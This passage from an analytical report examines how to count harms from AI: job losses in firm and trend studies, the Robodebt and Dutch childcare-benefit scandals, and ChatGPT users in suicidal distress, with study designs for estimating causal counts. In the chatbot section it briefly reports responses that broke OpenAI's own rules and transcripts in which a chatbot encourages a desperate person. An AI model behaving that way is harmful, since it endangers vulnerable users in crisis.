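### Exposed tasks and growing firms

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how AI affects the tasks within a job. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured how exposed each occupation's tasks were at each firm, meaning how far the AI the firm used could do them. Demand for an occupation fell as the average exposure of its tasks rose, but fell less when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could move their effort to the others. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) give an example of each extreme.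 Automatic telephone switching took over nearly everything operators did, whereas a program that files expense reports would leave academic economists more time for economics.

Hampole and colleagues dealt with selection by using firms' past patterns of recruiting from particular universities. These patterns affected firms' use of AI but, the researchers argue, did not affect staffing in other ways. They found that overall employment changed little, because firms that used AI became more productive and hired people for other jobs. This is a net result, and people in exposed occupations may not get the new jobs.

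Their data run from 2010 to 2023, so they mostly describe older kinds of AI. The other studies end between December 2024 and June 2025, so none of them can show the effects of later systems.

Nearly all the findings can be right at once because the studies measure different things. A Danish employer who encourages staff to use a chatbot has done much less than an American firm that recruits specialists to build AI into its systems. Copilot affects programmers, while the Danish average includes teachers and office clerks. The Danish estimate for software developers alone is imprecise. Firms can also respond to AI without changing headcount. Wang and colleagues attribute 52 percent of the decline in AI exposure in US job adverts since late 2023 to employers advertising fewer exposed jobs, and 39.5 percent to employers rewriting the jobs they still advertise.

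The two Copilot results are the hardest to reconcile. They cover different periods, which may explain part of the conflict because early buyers may have been experimenting, but selection more likely explains most of it.

### When customers move to a rival

Even a perfect comparison between similar firms misses jobs lost because customers left for a competitor that adopted AI. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people to do 100 units of work. Firm A adopts AI, which lets 80 people do what 100 did before, and firm B does not. Total demand stays at 200 units, but A may use its lower costs to win some of B's customers.

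| Work that moves from B to A | Staff at A | Staff at B | Jobs lost in total | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 100 | 20 | AI cost A 20 jobs |
| 11 units | 89 | 89 | 22 | AI had no effect |
| 20 units | 96 | 80 | 24 | AI saved A 16 jobs |

The more customers A takes from B, the better AI looks in the comparison and the more jobs disappear. If lower prices also brought in new customers, fewer jobs would disappear, but the comparison could still be wrong. Adopters also distort the comparison when they recruit staff from competitors. If five people move from B to A, the gap in staff numbers between the firms grows by ten, although nobody has lost work.

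Economists call this the missing intercept, because a comparison between firms cannot show changes that both share. Hosseini and Lichtinger list it among the limits of their study. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that it is small in Denmark, since adopters can affect other firms only if their own employment or pay changes, and they found no difference in either between adopters and other firms. Finding no difference is not enough by itself to establish this, because both kinds of firm can shrink equally, as in the middle row of the table.

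Their better evidence is that the 11 occupations accounted for a steady 20 percent of all hours and earnings in Denmark before and after chatbots arrived, which makes a large loss across both groups unlikely. They also report that 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings, but this is weaker evidence because they sampled people who still had jobs in these occupations in June 2024. Anyone already laid off because their employer had lost work to a rival would not have been asked.

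### Records that would settle more

The most useful records would show when a firm adopted AI and what it had planned to do about staff before then. Suppose a company freezes hiring in February and buys AI in April to help its remaining staff cope. Annual data would show only that the firm adopted AI and hired fewer people that year. The dates of the purchase and the hiring decision would show that the freeze came first, and the hiring plan would show whether the company already expected to adopt AI when it imposed the freeze.

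Meng and Chen would link AI use to records of departures, replacements and contracts as well as hiring. A firm can decide to shrink without dismissing anyone, and only a record of which departing workers it chose not to replace would reveal that decision. Contract records would distinguish a dismissal from a temporary job that the firm did not renew.

Each existing source has only part of the data needed. GitHub has records of the month in which a firm bought Copilot but relies on LinkedIn for data on the firm's staff. Statistics Denmark has monthly records of everyone's job but must ask workers whether their employers use AI. Linking licence dates from several vendors to official employment records would provide both kinds of data, and measuring how many people use each tool would distinguish firms that are only trying it from firms that have changed how they work.

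Better dates would not remove selection, because a firm that expects a bad year may buy AI before it cuts staff. An AI vendor could solve this by choosing at random which firms receive an early offer. Offering the tool to random workers within a firm would not work, because the firm makes the hiring decisions. To also count jobs lost at rival firms, the vendor would have to make the offer to every firm in randomly chosen local markets.

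## From a gap between groups to a national total

Comparing occupations or firms produces a relative gap, but most people who ask how many jobs have been lost to AI want a total. Multiplying the gap by the number of workers in exposed jobs may not give the right total. The Stanford payroll study found that young people's employment in exposed jobs had fallen 19 percent behind their employment in other jobs. If 100,000 young people held exposed jobs, this multiplication would give 19,000 jobs lost.

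But very different histories can produce the same 19 percent. Suppose a country starts with 200,000 young workers, half in exposed jobs and half in other jobs.

| What happened | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs shrank | 81,000 | 100,000 | −19,000 |
| Other jobs grew | 100,000 | 123,500 | +23,500 |
| People moved between them | 89,500 | 110,500 | 0 |
| Both shrank | 72,900 | 90,000 | −37,100 |

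In every row, exposed jobs end up 19 percent lower than if they had kept pace with other jobs. The multiplication gives the right answer only where exposed jobs shrank and nothing else changed.

In the row where people moved, 10,500 of them work in other jobs instead of exposed ones. Each of them makes one group smaller and the other larger, so the gap counts them twice. Taking 19 percent of 110,500 gives 21,000 "missing" jobs, even though nobody in the country is out of work. Some of the movers may earn less. The real payroll figures, a fall of about 11 percent in exposed jobs and a rise of about 10 percent in others, look most like this row. Since the study traced the gap to hiring, the movers would mostly be graduates who took a first job outside the exposed group.

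Where other jobs grew, the total depends on why they grew, which payroll records don't show. If the whole economy was expanding, exposed jobs should have grown too, and the country has 23,500 fewer jobs than it would have had without AI, even though employment rose. If AI caused the growth, for example by making other businesses cheaper to run, it created 23,500 jobs and eliminated none.

### The effect that comparisons cancel out

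Where both groups shrank, multiplication gives 17,100 lost jobs (19 percent of 90,000), fewer than half of the 37,100 that disappeared. If AI also caused the 10 percent fall in other jobs, perhaps because laid-off office workers spent less in shops and restaurants, the comparison leaves out those losses. This is the missing intercept again, the effect that both groups share, but here it applies to a whole economy instead of rival firms.

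The effect can also be positive, and one such effect is already large. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports an estimate by Goldman Sachs economists that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 above trend since 2022. Builders and electricians hold some of the jobs least exposed to AI, so they belong to the comparison group. Each one hired to build a data centre widens the gap between exposed and other jobs, and a reader who takes the gap for a loss would count the new job as harm done by AI.

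A researcher has to get the shared part from another source, usually a model of how prices, spending and wages connect one group to another.

### How economists got a total for robots

The best precedent is *Robots and Jobs*, a 2020 study of industrial robots by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They compared the 722 commuting zones, areas within which people both live and work, that cover the mainland United States. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots between 1990 and 2007 from its initial mix of industries and how fast robots spread through those industries. Since a US industry might buy robots because it was in trouble, they used the spread of robots in European countries to isolate the part of US adoption that came from better technology.

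Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population with jobs by about 0.39 percentage points relative to other zones, or about six jobs per robot. The United States added roughly 120,000 robots in the period, so simply multiplying would give about 720,000 lost jobs.

Zones trade with each other, so when robots make cars cheaper, buyers everywhere have more money left for other things, and some of the resulting jobs appear in places with no car plants. Comparing zones misses any gain that all of them share. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore built a model of trade between the zones, with assumptions about how much money robots save and how readily buyers switch to cheaper goods. In the model, the national effect of one more robot per thousand workers was about 0.2 points instead of 0.39.

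In an example with two zones of equal size, one adds two robots per thousand workers and the other adds none, so the average is one. Comparing them shows employment in the robot zone falling 0.78 points relative to the other. If cheaper goods raise employment by 0.19 points in both, employment is down 0.59 points in the robot zone and up 0.19 in the other, an average fall of 0.20. At that rate, each robot reduced national employment by 3.3 jobs, for a total of about 400,000.

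The first half of this calculation comes from data and the second half from the model, so the total is less certain than the local effect. In a 2017 working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo had estimated the loss at between 360,000 and 670,000 jobs. Still, readers who disagree with the final figure can see which assumption to change, which they can't do with most totals for AI.

Repeating the exercise for generative AI would be harder because chatbots are available everywhere, whereas robots were in particular factories and many zones had almost none. Lichtenberg reports that a quarter of US establishments now use AI, so even the least affected area is affected, and a translator may lose clients to software even in a town where no firm has adopted AI. The effect shared by all areas made the national loss from robots smaller than the figure obtained by multiplication. For AI, it could make the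 loss smaller or larger, depending on whether the gains from data centres and cheaper services outweigh the lost spending.

### Jobs missing from a trend

A trend gap is the number of jobs there would be if earlier growth had continued, minus the number that exist. It needs no comparison group. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, calculated the gap for American white-collar jobs. Irwin and Brown report that there were about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with about 33.4 million if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. The difference is the 1.5 million missing jobs reported in headlines.

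White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which accounts for less than half of the gap of about 1.5 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that employers would have added if employment had followed the trend. The gap also doesn't measure how many people are out of work, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, and many people who would once have gone into office work presumably hold one of those.

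The size of the gap depends heavily on the years used to fit the trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Gad Levanon, found a gap twice as large, about 8 percent of expected employment. Levanon fitted a trend of 1.9 percent a year to 2015–2019 and extended it from December 2019 to early 2026. His group of industries (information, finance, and professional and business services) also seems somewhat larger than the one in the November report, but the choice of years matters more. The years from 2005 include the financial crisis, which flattens the trend, while Levanon's five years include no recession.

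The table shows how much this choice can change the result. It assumes 33 million jobs at the end of 2019 and 34 million six years later, roughly matching Levanon's industries. The second row uses the average growth from 2010 to 2019 reported in Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026).

| Assumed growth after 2019 | Jobs the trend predicts | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
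| 1.9 percent a year | 36.9 million | 2.9 million |
| 569,000 jobs a year | 36.4 million | 2.4 million |
| 1.2 percent a year | 35.4 million | 1.4 million |
| 0.5 percent a year | 34.0 million | None |

Each tenth of a percentage point in the assumed growth rate changes the estimate of missing jobs by about 200,000. That is close to the total layoffs US employers have ever attributed to AI.

The estimate also depends on its starting point. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that these industries added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and have since lost 19,000 a month. Had they kept adding 49,000, they would have had about 2.5 million more jobs by May 2026. But that calculation starts at the peak of a hiring boom, so it assumes that employment at the peak was normal. Levanon avoids this by starting from 2019.

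### Every cause at once

The trend shows where employment would be if nothing had changed since the baseline years, rather than, as Levanon describes it, where employment would be if generative AI had never arrived. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers themselves name higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as possible contributors. A trend gap includes the effects of these factors along with those of AI and of causes nobody has thought of.

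American manufacturing had 3 million fewer jobs in 2006 than in 2000, a fall of 18 percent, according to Axios. Attributing the whole fall to robots, which were spreading quickly then, would be badly misleading. Even if all 400,000 of the jobs in Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate had disappeared from factories in those six years, robots would explain about 13 percent of the fall. Competition from China, the movement of production abroad and the 2001 recession contributed more.

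Levanon's most important argument for a large role for AI is that a gap caused by temporary shocks should narrow as they fade, whereas this one is widening. But a gap measured against a rising trend line widens whenever growth slows permanently. If white-collar growth had dropped from 1.9 to 0.5 percent a year only because fewer people were reaching working age, the shortfall would increase by about half a million jobs every year without any new cause. So the widening is evidence against a temporary cause, but it doesn't distinguish AI from other lasting causes.

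He also points out that the shortfall extends beyond technology. Professional and business services account for about 2 million of the 3 million missing jobs, finance for 735,000 and information for 246,000, and each of the three is roughly 8 percent below its trend. This is a reasonable argument against blaming over-hiring by software companies. However, if AI were the main cause, one would expect a larger shortfall where its use is heaviest, and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use it, compared with 25 percent of all establishments. Professional and business services also include temporary agency workers, security guards and cleaners, few of whom a chatbot could replace.

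Finally, he points out that output in these industries kept growing while employment stalled, so each worker now produces more. AI could explain this, but so could overhiring in 2021, if employers then found they could manage with fewer people.

One finding in the November report relates more directly to AI. In industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. The decline is modest; a share that averaged 20 percent, for example, would have fallen to between 18.4 and 19.4 percent. The average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when employers short of staff may have been unusually willing to take beginners.

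### Goldman Sachs's monthly figure

The most widely quoted estimate of jobs lost to AI each month is a Goldman Sachs figure that Fortune (2026) credits to Elsie Peng, an economist at the bank. She separated the jobs in which AI replaces workers from those in which it makes them more productive. She estimated that, over the year to April 2026, replacement removed about 25,000 jobs a month and higher productivity added about 9,000, for a net loss of 16,000. Higher productivity can add jobs because workers who produce more cheaply can attract more demand, as Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) explains.

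By June the estimate was about 11,000 a month in AI-affected industries, according to *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Miami Herald reports that Joseph Briggs of Goldman put the loss at 10,000 to 15,000 a month, concentrated in technology, management consulting and graphic design.

The net loss of 16,000 jobs a month comes to 192,000 a year. A count of the people whose work AI took over would start from the 25,000 a month, which comes to 300,000 a year. Goldman also estimated that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. With a US labour force of about 170 million, that is some 170,000 people, which is close to the net loss of 192,000, though both figures come from the same analysis.

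Goldman's estimate is too small to check against the monthly jobs report. In November 2026, US payrolls fell by 6,000, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. That miss of 96,000 was almost nine times the monthly job loss Goldman estimates, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised September and October down by another 78,000 in the same release. The Bureau also doesn't break down job changes by cause, so the estimate is only as reliable as the bank's method of separating AI from other causes.

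That method appears to rest on comparing workers whose jobs AI can replace to different degrees. *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, a summary on a financial news site, reports that the same research also found a pay gap between entry-level and experienced workers about 3.3 percentage points wider where exposure to replacement is one standard deviation higher. In Goldman's later tracker, industries with more AI adoption likewise have weaker payroll growth. To get a national number from a relationship like this, an economist multiplies the slope by each industry's exposure or adoption and adds up the results. This assumes that AI has no effect on an industry with no exposure or adoption. Acemoglu and Restrepo replaced that assumption with a model.

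According to the same summary, Goldman cautioned that the true net effect is probably smaller because the analysis understates some offsetting gains. Data centres may be the largest of these. Lichtenberg reports that the bank's estimate of the extra construction jobs rose from 212,000 in June to 319,000 in December, or about 18,000 a month, which is more than the 11,000 lost. He warns against comparing such numbers directly. The construction figure is a trend gap and has all the weaknesses of one, part of the rise could be a revision, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. A dismissed graphic designer is also unlikely to become an electrician within a few months, so many people could be harmed even if the net total is near zero.

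### The Yale Budget Lab's tracker

Other researchers have looked for a national effect and found none. The best-known attempt is a tracker that the Yale Budget Lab began publishing in October 2025. It uses the monthly household survey to estimate the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the mix of occupations at ChatGPT's release. If a workforce of 500 clerks and 500 carers becomes one of 450 clerks and 550 carers, that share is 5 percent. The Budget Lab found that the American mix was changing only a little faster than it had after the arrival of personal computers and the internet, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT.

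This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval, but weaker evidence about the number of jobs lost, because the mix of occupations can stay the same while total employment falls. If every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, the measure would stay at zero. It could also miss a good deal of harm within occupations, such as when experienced accountants keep their jobs while graduates find none.

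The Budget Lab has since compared exposed occupations with a synthetic group, a weighted blend of other occupations, and this too shows no clear decline. McKinsey summarises the Budget Lab as finding no clear economy-wide effect of AI so far, while noting that the growing divergence between younger and older graduates would be consistent with effects on people starting their careers.

### What "no detectable effect" rules out

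A null result, meaning one that researchers can't distinguish from zero, is easily mistaken for a finding of zero. Meng and Chen asked how large a loss the null results on generative AI rule out. They compared that loss with what they call full conversion, in which employers turn all the time AI saves into job cuts.

The calculation starts from a survey in which American workers report how much they use generative AI. The share of working hours spent with it rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 6.3 percent in mid-2026. For the dates covered by the Budget Lab's comparison, workers report saving 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes, for each hour of use. If the saved time were fully converted into job losses, employment would fall by about 0.36 percent for every 1 percent of work time done with AI.

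Meng and Chen then repeated a simplified version of the Budget Lab's comparison, using household survey data from the first quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. Employment in exposed occupations grew about 1.3 percent more than in other occupations. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a relative fall of about 5 percent to a relative rise of nearly 8 percent.

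Comparing the 5 percent with the yardstick depends on how much more AI the exposed group uses. The paper's figures imply that it does about 13 percentage points more of its work with AI than the comparison group. If employers had converted every saved hour into lower employment, the exposed group's employment would have fallen by 0.36 × 13, or about 4.7 percent, relative to the comparison group. The data are compatible with a fall of up to 5 percent, or 0.39 per unit of AI time. That is just above the 0.36 of full conversion, so the comparison can't rule out full conversion.

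It does come close. The estimate is slightly positive, so smaller losses fit the data better than full conversion does. But with an interval this wide, a researcher would probably have reported no detectable effect about two times in three even if full conversion had happened. Converting half of the saved hours would have been even harder to detect.

National figures give a sense of how large an effect could go undetected. Workers report saving between 1.4 and 2.2 percent of their time, and the same share of the country's 159 million jobs is 2.2 to 3.5 million. Even half of that is more than a million, and Goldman's 192,000 a year is far too small for a comparison between groups to confirm or refute. A finding of "no detectable effect" therefore doesn't mean that no more than a handful of jobs were affected. Nor is it evidence of hidden losses, since the same interval allows a substantial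 gain.

Meng and Chen's test holds only under several assumptions.

- Exposed and other occupations would have followed parallel trends without AI.
- Workers who lose an exposed job do not move into the comparison group.
- AI has no effect that reaches both groups.
- Employment responds to a given amount of AI time in the same way in every occupation, and the mix of occupations within each group stays fixed.
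- Time spent with AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score.
- The workers who answered the survey about AI, all aged 18 to 64, resemble the people in the employment data.

The assumption that AI time is proportional to exposure is the most doubtful of these. Meng and Chen compared 22 broad groups of occupations and found that AI hours rose with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as proportionality requires (a slope of 0.23, with a range from slightly below zero to 0.56). If that held for individual occupations, exposed workers would do only about 3 percentage points more of their work with AI, and full conversion would lower their relative employment by about 1 percent. A comparison that can't exclude a 5 percent fall would have almost no chance of detecting a 1 percent fall. Meng and Chen treat the slope as descriptive, since broad groups may hide differences between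 the occupations inside them. The comparison could exclude full conversion only if the slope exceeded 1.10.

Small technical choices can also reverse the conclusion when the two numbers are this close. In a version that allows for the trend from 2015 to 2019, the bound is 0.38. An earlier run of that version, which estimated the uncertainty from only 499 random resamples of the data, excluded full conversion, but a run with almost 2 million resamples did not. Meng and Chen also acknowledge that they chose several settings after seeing the results.

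Other comparisons are less precise. One, based on a study by Bharat Chandar, one of the Stanford economists, gives a bound of 0.45 against a yardstick of 0.35. Another follows 686 occupations in a large survey of employers from May 2022 to May 2025. Its margin of error would have to be 51 to 64 percent smaller to rule out full conversion.

Job losses are particularly hard to detect in unemployment figures. Most unemployed people find another job or give up the search within a few months, so the number unemployed at any one time is small compared with the number who pass through unemployment. Meng and Chen assume that a quarter of lost jobs lead to unemployment and that 45 percent of the unemployed leave unemployment each month. On those assumptions, for every 100 jobs lost since late 2022, fewer than three people would on average be unemployed at any one time. Anthropic's researchers, who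 found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers, said they could have detected a difference of about 1 percentage point. A very large number of jobs could disappear before the unemployment rate moved that much.

Null results will become more informative as people use AI more, because full conversion would then imply a larger fall in employment, and the same margin of error would rule out a wider range of conversion rates. Meng and Chen want trackers to publish AI hours for each occupation and the weights they use alongside the employment figures. Readers could then work out how many jobs might have been lost despite a finding of "no effect".

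## Counting reported cases: welfare decisions, chatbots and incident databases

Comparisons between groups can yield a number of lost jobs without identifying anyone who lost one. For some other harms, the people affected can be identified. When a government wrongly demands money from people on benefits, it sends each of them a letter and keeps a copy, so investigators can later count the recipients. Australia and the Netherlands both have records of this kind, but it is uncertain how much of the harm to attribute to AI.

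### Australia's Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover money it believed it had overpaid benefit recipients. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary held by the country's banking regulator, the scheme covered payments from the 2010–11 financial year onward and relied heavily on "income averaging". The Department of Human Services spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared each share with what the person had declared for that fortnight.

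Suppose a cook earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job, claims benefits and truthfully declares no income. Averaging the year's income assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the cook appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits. People in this position had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into the scheme, called the method "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence (preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

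There are at least three counts of the victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, about A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. This figure may include people who received a letter requiring them to account for their income but never received a debt. Those who spent months worrying about the letter were arguably harmed too, so all three numbers could be right.

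None of these is quite a but-for count. Some of the 433,000 had been overpaid, and a careful check would have found a debt, perhaps a smaller one. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government settled a class action in 2020 and cancelled every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging. This was sensible, because separating out the genuine overpayments would have meant investigating hundreds of thousands of people again. As a result, though, the register lists people with unlawful debts, whether or not they owed anything.

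Counting the people affected by Robodebt as harmed by AI depends on whether dividing annual income by 26 is AI. The European Union's AI Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, according to the definitions on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page. Averaging hardly fits, because officials wrote the rule in advance and the computer only applied it. Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* describes the scheme as relying on decision-making algorithms, a broader category. The AI count is therefore zero under the EU's definition, and up to half a million if any automated decision qualifies.

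Automation was still a but-for cause of most of the debts, since staff checking each case by hand could hardly have raised so many. So was the officials' decision to continue the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging while the scheme was running. It also describes how warning flags on vulnerable people's files lapsed, exposing those people to a process meant to exclude them. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. Anyone who received such a debt in 2018 would have been spared if officials had stopped when the criticism began.

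The royal commission looked for fault and found it in people. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that the commission criticised several public officials, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, for failing to properly investigate the use of averaging. The commission also concluded that elements of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong, appeared to exist. Blaming officials does not reduce the number of debts that automation caused, because a computer system can be a but-for cause of a harm even when only people are to blame for it.

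### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case did involve a system that learned from data. From 2013 the tax authority, which pays parents an allowance towards childcare, used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud. Lacking Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand without knowing why they had scored highly. Under the authority's reading of the law, a parent who had made a small mistake could have to repay the whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros.

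About 69,500 parents had come forward by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report by the Dutch government. Two years later, officials had assessed nearly all of them. A document of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, gives the minimum payment for a recognised victim as €30,000 and the average as €40,400. Answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), its upper house, put the total paid by the end of 2025 at just over €1.7 billion. Dividing the total by the average gives about 42,000 recognised parents, or six in ten of those who applied. This number covers only parents who applied and whom officials believed, so it leaves out their children and any parents who distrusted the authority too much to apply.

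Officials did not have to decide whether the model had selected each of these parents. Some families had come under suspicion in other ways, such as through fraud investigations of childminding agencies. The parliamentary committee that examined the affair in 2020 blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament itself and the administrative courts, which had for years accepted the harsh reading of the law. The government resigned over the committee's findings in January 2021.

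Even with complete records of the model's choices, the harm would be hard to count, because a risk model affects who is harmed as well as how many. Suppose an office can check 1,000 of several hundred thousand applications a month. Of the 1,000 the model picks, 300 contain a mistake, while a random sample would contain 100. If every mistake found costs a family its whole allowance, checks chosen by the model ruin 300 families, compared with 100 for random checks. Nearly all of the 300 would have escaped a random check, so they can truthfully trace their loss to the model. But using the model also spared about 100 other families, who will never know, so the net harm is 200 families. If the law had let the office recover only the amount of the mistake, few families would have been ruined either way.

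The Dutch state has had to adopt rules about causation to compensate parents for further losses, such as lost income. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, officials using the standard route ask for more evidence from parents who had repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years, or whose demand the authority had quickly corrected. They do not presume that the affair caused these parents' other losses, much as a doctor might doubt that a very small dose made a patient ill. The €30,000 minimum requires no such judgement. About 60 percent of recognised parents received exactly that sum, and the other 40 percent must have averaged about €56,000. A flat payment is quick and spares families another investigation, though it will exceed some parents' losses. In a 2026 letter, the government responded to questions from parliament after the newspaper NRC reported possible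 overcompensation.

### What 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users means

Nobody has a register of people harmed by conversations with chatbots. The most quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that in a given week about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied this to roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. The same calculation gives 560,000 people (0.07 percent) with possible signs of psychosis or mania, some of whom are also in the first group.

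These are estimates of people in distress who use ChatGPT. Many would have been just as distressed without it, some may have felt better afterwards, and others may have felt worse. The estimates resemble a count of people who mention suicidal thoughts to their family doctor in a week, which does not measure how many people their doctors had harmed.

The weekly figure is also an uncertain count of people in distress. OpenAI explains that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, if 800,000 of the 800 million users really do show signs of suicidal planning, a detector that catches 80 percent of them finds 640,000. If it also wrongly flags just 0.07 percent of everyone else, it adds about 560,000 people, for a total of 1.2 million. Almost half of the flagged users would be false alarms, and the detector would have missed 160,000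 users who do show signs. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because many of the same people will appear in more than one week.

The closest thing to a measure of the chatbot's bad conduct is the share of its responses that break OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI estimates that its update to GPT-5, then the default model, cut such responses in conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65 percent. Readers cannot tell from this percentage how many bad responses remain or what happened to the people who received them. Clinicians also agreed on whether a response was bad only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

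### Deaths that would have happened anyway

The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, roughly 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, one would expect about 72,000 suicides a year among 800 million ChatGPT users, or nearly 1,400 a week, if ChatGPT had no effect. The real figure probably differs, because its users include few young children, among whom suicide is very rare, and are spread unevenly across countries.

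An attributable count is the number of suicides that occurred among users minus the number that would have occurred without the chatbot. The 72,000 is a rough guess at the number without the chatbot, and nobody knows the number that occurred. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk by 1 percent, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year. That is much smaller than the uncertainty in the 72,000, so the calculation can't show whether the chatbot causes more suicides than it prevents.

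A list of cases can't settle whether ChatGPT contributes to its users' deaths. So many deaths are expected among its users that some people will have discussed their despair with it shortly before they died, even if it made no difference to any of them. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* mentions a family's lawsuit over ChatGPT's role in a boy's death. Such a suit requires a relative who finds the conversations, a lawyer willing to take the case, and a country whose courts will hear it. The number of lawsuits therefore depends on these things as well as on the number of deaths, and people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue.

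Lawsuits can still be strong evidence about single cases, because a transcript shows exactly what the chatbot wrote. OpenAI admits in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems have failed to block some content they should have blocked, usually because the software that rates messages underestimated how serious they were. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages a desperate person is good evidence that the product was defective, but weaker evidence that the person would have lived if the chatbot had replied properly.

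Some users also credit chatbots with preventing harm. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and reported in 2024 that 3 percent of them credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. Like a bereaved family's claim, these reports are beliefs about what would have happened otherwise, and all the students had chosen to use the product. A 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth is a better test of benefit because it randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use Therabot, a therapy chatbot, or to wait. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 percent among users with depression, a larger improvement than on the waiting list. But staff supervised Therabot's conversations, and the trial was far too small to measure deaths, so the result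 can't simply be applied to general-purpose chatbots.

### Study designs that could give a count

Epidemiologists often use case-control studies to investigate rare outcomes. They start with people who suffered the harm, choose similar people who did not, and compare how many in each group had earlier been exposed to the suspected cause.

| Group | People | Had long emotional conversations with a chatbot in the previous month |
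|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide | 1,000 | 60 (6%) |
| Living, same age, sex and district | 4,000 | 120 (3%) |
| Living, also similar in recent treatment for depression | 4,000 | 200 (5%) |

Those who died had about 2.1 times the odds of having had such conversations as the first group of living people. For a rare outcome, this odds ratio is close to a risk ratio, so about 31 of the 60 deaths would be attributable to the chatbot. But depressed people may be more likely both to confide in a chatbot and to die by suicide. When the comparison group has had similar treatment for depression, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the count to about 10. If chatbots made some people's depression worse, though, matching on treatment would hide part of the harm.

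The self-controlled case series, which Paddy Farrington developed in the 1990s to study the side effects of vaccines, avoids some of this problem by comparing each person with themselves at other times. Suppose 500 people went to hospital with a mental-health crisis during one year, and each had used a chatbot heavily for 10 of the 52 weeks. If heavy use made no difference, about 96 of the crises would fall in those weeks. If 144 did, the weekly rate during heavy use would be 1.7 times the rate in the other weeks. A person's childhood, income and inherited risks can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both periods.

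A bad month might explain both the heavy use and the crisis, though, since someone whose marriage is ending may talk to a chatbot all night and also end up in hospital. Researchers can check whether crises were already more frequent in the weeks just before heavy use began, which would suggest that the distress came first. The design suits hospital visits better than deaths, because a death leaves no later weeks to compare.

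Companies could remove these doubts by giving a new version to randomly chosen users first, but they would need a very large number of users. With one million people on each version, researchers would expect about 90 suicides a year in each group, so a 10 percent effect would change the count by 9, less than chance alone often does. With 100 million on each, the change would be 900 out of 9,000, which would stand out clearly. Few products other than the largest chatbots have enough users for this. The trial would also compare only the two versions, so it would not measure the effect of using a chatbot compared with using none. Researchers would have to link accounts to death records, which raises serious privacy problems, and most countries would need new rules to allow it.

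### Judging one case at a time

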